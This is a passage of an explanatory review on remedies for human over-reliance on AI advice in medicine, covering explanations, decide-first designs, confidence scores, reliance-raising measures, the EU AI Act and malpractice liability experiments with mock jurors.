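Researchers have tested several remedies for over-reliance, though none of the tests below concerns the choice of a caesarean. A common danger is that people who become warier of wrong advice will also reject more right advice. Suppose that a decision is yes or no and that a share e of the advice is wrong. If a measure lowers acceptance of wrong advice by x percentage points and acceptance of right advice by y points, it raises accuracy only if

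e × x > (1 − e) × y.

When 25 percent of the advice is wrong, a remedy improves accuracy only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice by more than three times as many percentage points as it reduces acceptance of correct advice. When 5 percent is wrong, the reduction has to be more than 19 times as large. A remedy that works in an experiment full of planted errors could therefore make people less accurate when they use better software. The requirement is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects wrong advice may choose another wrong answer.

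### Explanations

An explanation might help people notice when the software is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 US hospital clinicians who assessed written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model, and others had a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

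Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without the images and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without the images and 9.1 points with them. The loss was only about 2 points smaller with the images, a difference that could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

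Another experiment with image explanations also found little benefit. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own and 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction. Adding an image of what had influenced the AI brought their accuracy to 88.5 percent, not a significant further gain.

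Written reasoning seems more promising, but the evidence that it helps doctors catch errors is weak. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was right or wrong.

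| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | Gain in accuracy over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

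Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain over no advice. The researchers think it helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often with the reasoning, and GPT-4 also gave more correct diagnoses in this format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

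When GPT-4's advice was wrong, doctors did worst with the list of five. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. However, GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these were not always the same cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of the result.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when people can easily check them. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with AI suggestions. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more. Anyone can check a path by adding up the lengths along it, but they can't check a bright patch on an X-ray that way. Explanations can help even when the prediction is wrong. In *Investigating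 the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people reading radiology reports sometimes switched from their own wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction.

Some studies of explanations can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases where the advice was correct.

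### Making people decide first, wait or ask

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested both, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

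The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other designs required participants to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table's figures for right suggestions were calculated from the published averages for all meals and for wrong suggestions.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, wait or ask |
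|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on the meals where the AI was wrong but seems to have fallen by about 5 on the meals where it was right, which were three times as common. Overall accuracy remained well below the 75 percent participants could have reached by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient. None of the three designs did significantly better than the others.

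On 5-point scales, participants rated the three designs as somewhat more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences could be due to chance.

People who enjoy effortful thinking had the clearest reduction in over-reliance. The share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 77 to 57 percent, while the fall among other participants, from 50 to 37 percent, was not significant. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were also the ones who liked the designs less, and their trust in the AI and willingness to use it dropped significantly.

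Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't, but their evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8 to 29 percent in one group and from 9 to 26 percent in the other. People who enjoy thinking hard gained more on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement.

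Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (2025) quotes an expert who expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to tolerate more inconvenience than consumers, who would usually abandon a system that made them work. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ophthalmologists disliked having to justify certain decisions, and users in clinical settings found systems less useful when they delayed the advice. It also reports that asking people to decide before they see the advice can make them less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong.

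In research cited by the radiology study of explanation formats, diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Having doctors decide before they see advice could therefore make them less likely to change their wrong judgments as well as their correct ones.

### Organized information and late recommendations

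Software can also organize the evidence and leave the conclusion to the doctor. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 clinicians trained in emergency care for serious injuries. The clinicians heard 12 spoken reports on injured children, based on real cases, and had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

They had no support for three of the cases. For another three, a display collected the findings during the report and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same kind of display also recommended for or against each treatment at the end of the report. Nine of these 12 recommendations were right.

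Clinicians made better decisions with both information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had no clear benefit (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). But decisions did not differ significantly between the two displays, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations helped.

The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Of the final answers clinicians chose before the report ended, 64 percent were right in the cases with recommendations and 55 percent in the cases with information only. No recommendation had appeared by then, so differences between the cases, or chance, probably explain much of this gap. In a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on before they could see the recommendation.

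The published counts allow an estimate of both rates of appropriate reliance for the clinicians who answered before seeing the recommendation. When their answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, they switched to it in 15 of 66 decisions, a relative AI reliance of 0.23. When their answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 decisions, a relative self-reliance of 0.94. Late recommendations therefore did these clinicians little harm but left most of their correctable mistakes uncorrected.

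Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of clinicians deciding before they see the advice, although the researchers did not require a first answer. Some participants said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think. Twelve said they ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system had learned to make them.

### Confidence scores, training and feedback

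Telling people how sure the software is may not help them decide when to check it. In one of the ordinary designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. They did not perform significantly differently from participants who saw only the suggestion and explanation. Raees and Papangelis also list displayed uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

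A confidence score can help only if it tends to be low when the software is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable scores are harder to produce for language models than for older predictive software. Even a reliable score won't help a doctor who has no way to investigate a doubtful case.

There is little direct evidence on whether training reduces over-reliance. The trial in Pakistan of physicians trained in AI had no untrained comparison group. The flight simulator experiment showed that brief warnings are not enough.

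Feedback that shows users the right answers has worked better. In the chatbot experiments, it made lay users warier of a bad adviser and more trusting of one that was always right. In medicine, such feedback often comes late or not at all.

The effect of a safeguard may also wear off. The experiment with meals took about 15 minutes, whereas a radiologist might use the same software for years. A 30-second wait that prompts careful thought on the first scan might only irritate the radiologist by the hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi propose trials in which people gain and lose access to software at randomly chosen times. Researchers could then compare people who have used it throughout with people using it for the first time. They could use the same method to test whether a safeguard still works after months of use.

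### Measures that increase reliance

Other researchers have tried to make people rely on algorithms more. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The researchers suggest further tests of two such changes, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

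Neither measure helps people judge whether a particular answer is right, so both could lead people to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. Suppose people adopt the software's answer in 30 percent of disagreements, and a measure raises this to 50 percent without making them better at telling when the software is right. Their relative AI reliance then rises by 0.20, but their relative self-reliance falls by 0.20. The table shows the results for 100 yes-or-no cases, assuming the person's errors are independent of the software's.

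| Person's accuracy alone | Software's accuracy | Final accuracy at 30% | Final accuracy at 50% | Right answers given up at 30% | Right answers given up at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 76% | 80% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 74% | 70% | 9.6 | 16 |

The measure increases over-reliance errors in both rows. With the better software, the advice helps people more than it hurts them, so discouraging them from using it would be a mistake. With the worse software, the measure lowers their accuracy further below the 80 percent they could reach alone. An effect of 0.23 is therefore beneficial only when people should give the software more weight than they do.

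### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance by requiring the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and to disregard or override the system's output.

These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

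Knowing about automation bias may not change behavior much by itself, just as a reminder to check other indicators did not stop pilots from acting on a false fire warning. The right to override software is also less useful to doctors who fear being sued for overriding it, a fear that some clinicians in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues expressed.

### How liability can push doctors to defer

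Experiments with mock jurors suggest this fear is reasonable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. More than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table combines Bettelheim's figures for the brain bleed with those in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

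| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

When the AI had found the lung cancer, 78.7 percent of participants sided with the patient. Fewer blamed the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, perhaps because some had assumed the AI was almost never wrong.

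In all these cases, the radiologist had made a mistake. The experiment did not include a radiologist who correctly dismissed a false alarm, and such a case would seldom reach a court because the patient would have no injury to sue over. But a radiologist looking at a flagged scan doesn't know whether the flag is a false alarm.

Suppose she considers 100 flagged scans normal, but five of them show a bleed. If she dismisses all the flags and the five patients sue, she would lose three or four of the cases, going by the percentages in the table, compared with about three without the AI. If she orders further tests for all 100 patients, she may avoid the lawsuits, but 95 patients would have tests they didn't need. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. The law would then encourage doctors to act on the software's alarms even when they have good reason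 to think the alarms are false.

Reading the scan twice may reduce this pressure. In a later experiment, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, an AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Of the mock jurors, 75 percent blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53 percent blamed one who had read it twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that the researchers used the same hypothetical case as before, so the second reading seems to have removed most of the extra blame. If the first reading comes before the AI's result, the radiologist also forms a judgment before seeing the AI's. But a second reading takes time, which hospitals often hope to save by using AI.

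Agreement with AI can also make a treatment look more reasonable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed that recommendation or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

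| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' third rating as 60.07, an obvious typo for 6.07.) Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that rejecting the AI's advice was rated worse than accepting it only when the AI had recommended standard care. When it had recommended nonstandard care, the two choices got similar ratings. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had found the same pattern among US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

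But a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also departs from standard care, which could lower the rating by itself. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In all six such comparisons in the table, the doctor was rated more reasonable when the AI agreed, and the difference was significant in four. The physicians' ratings matter most in Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. The differences were modest, at less than a point on the scale, and participants did not have to reach a verdict.

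Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that in November the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The association wants to hold responsible the companies that make the software, and the hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use it. At present a developer may escape liability by leaving the final decision to the doctor, as happened in an Alabama case about a heart-screening tool.

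The effect on over-reliance would depend on the details of the law. A law that protected doctors who followed wrong advice, but not those who overrode right advice, would give doctors another reason to defer. The association also wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance, which could help doctors decide how much to rely on the advice and help jurors judge doctors who reject it.
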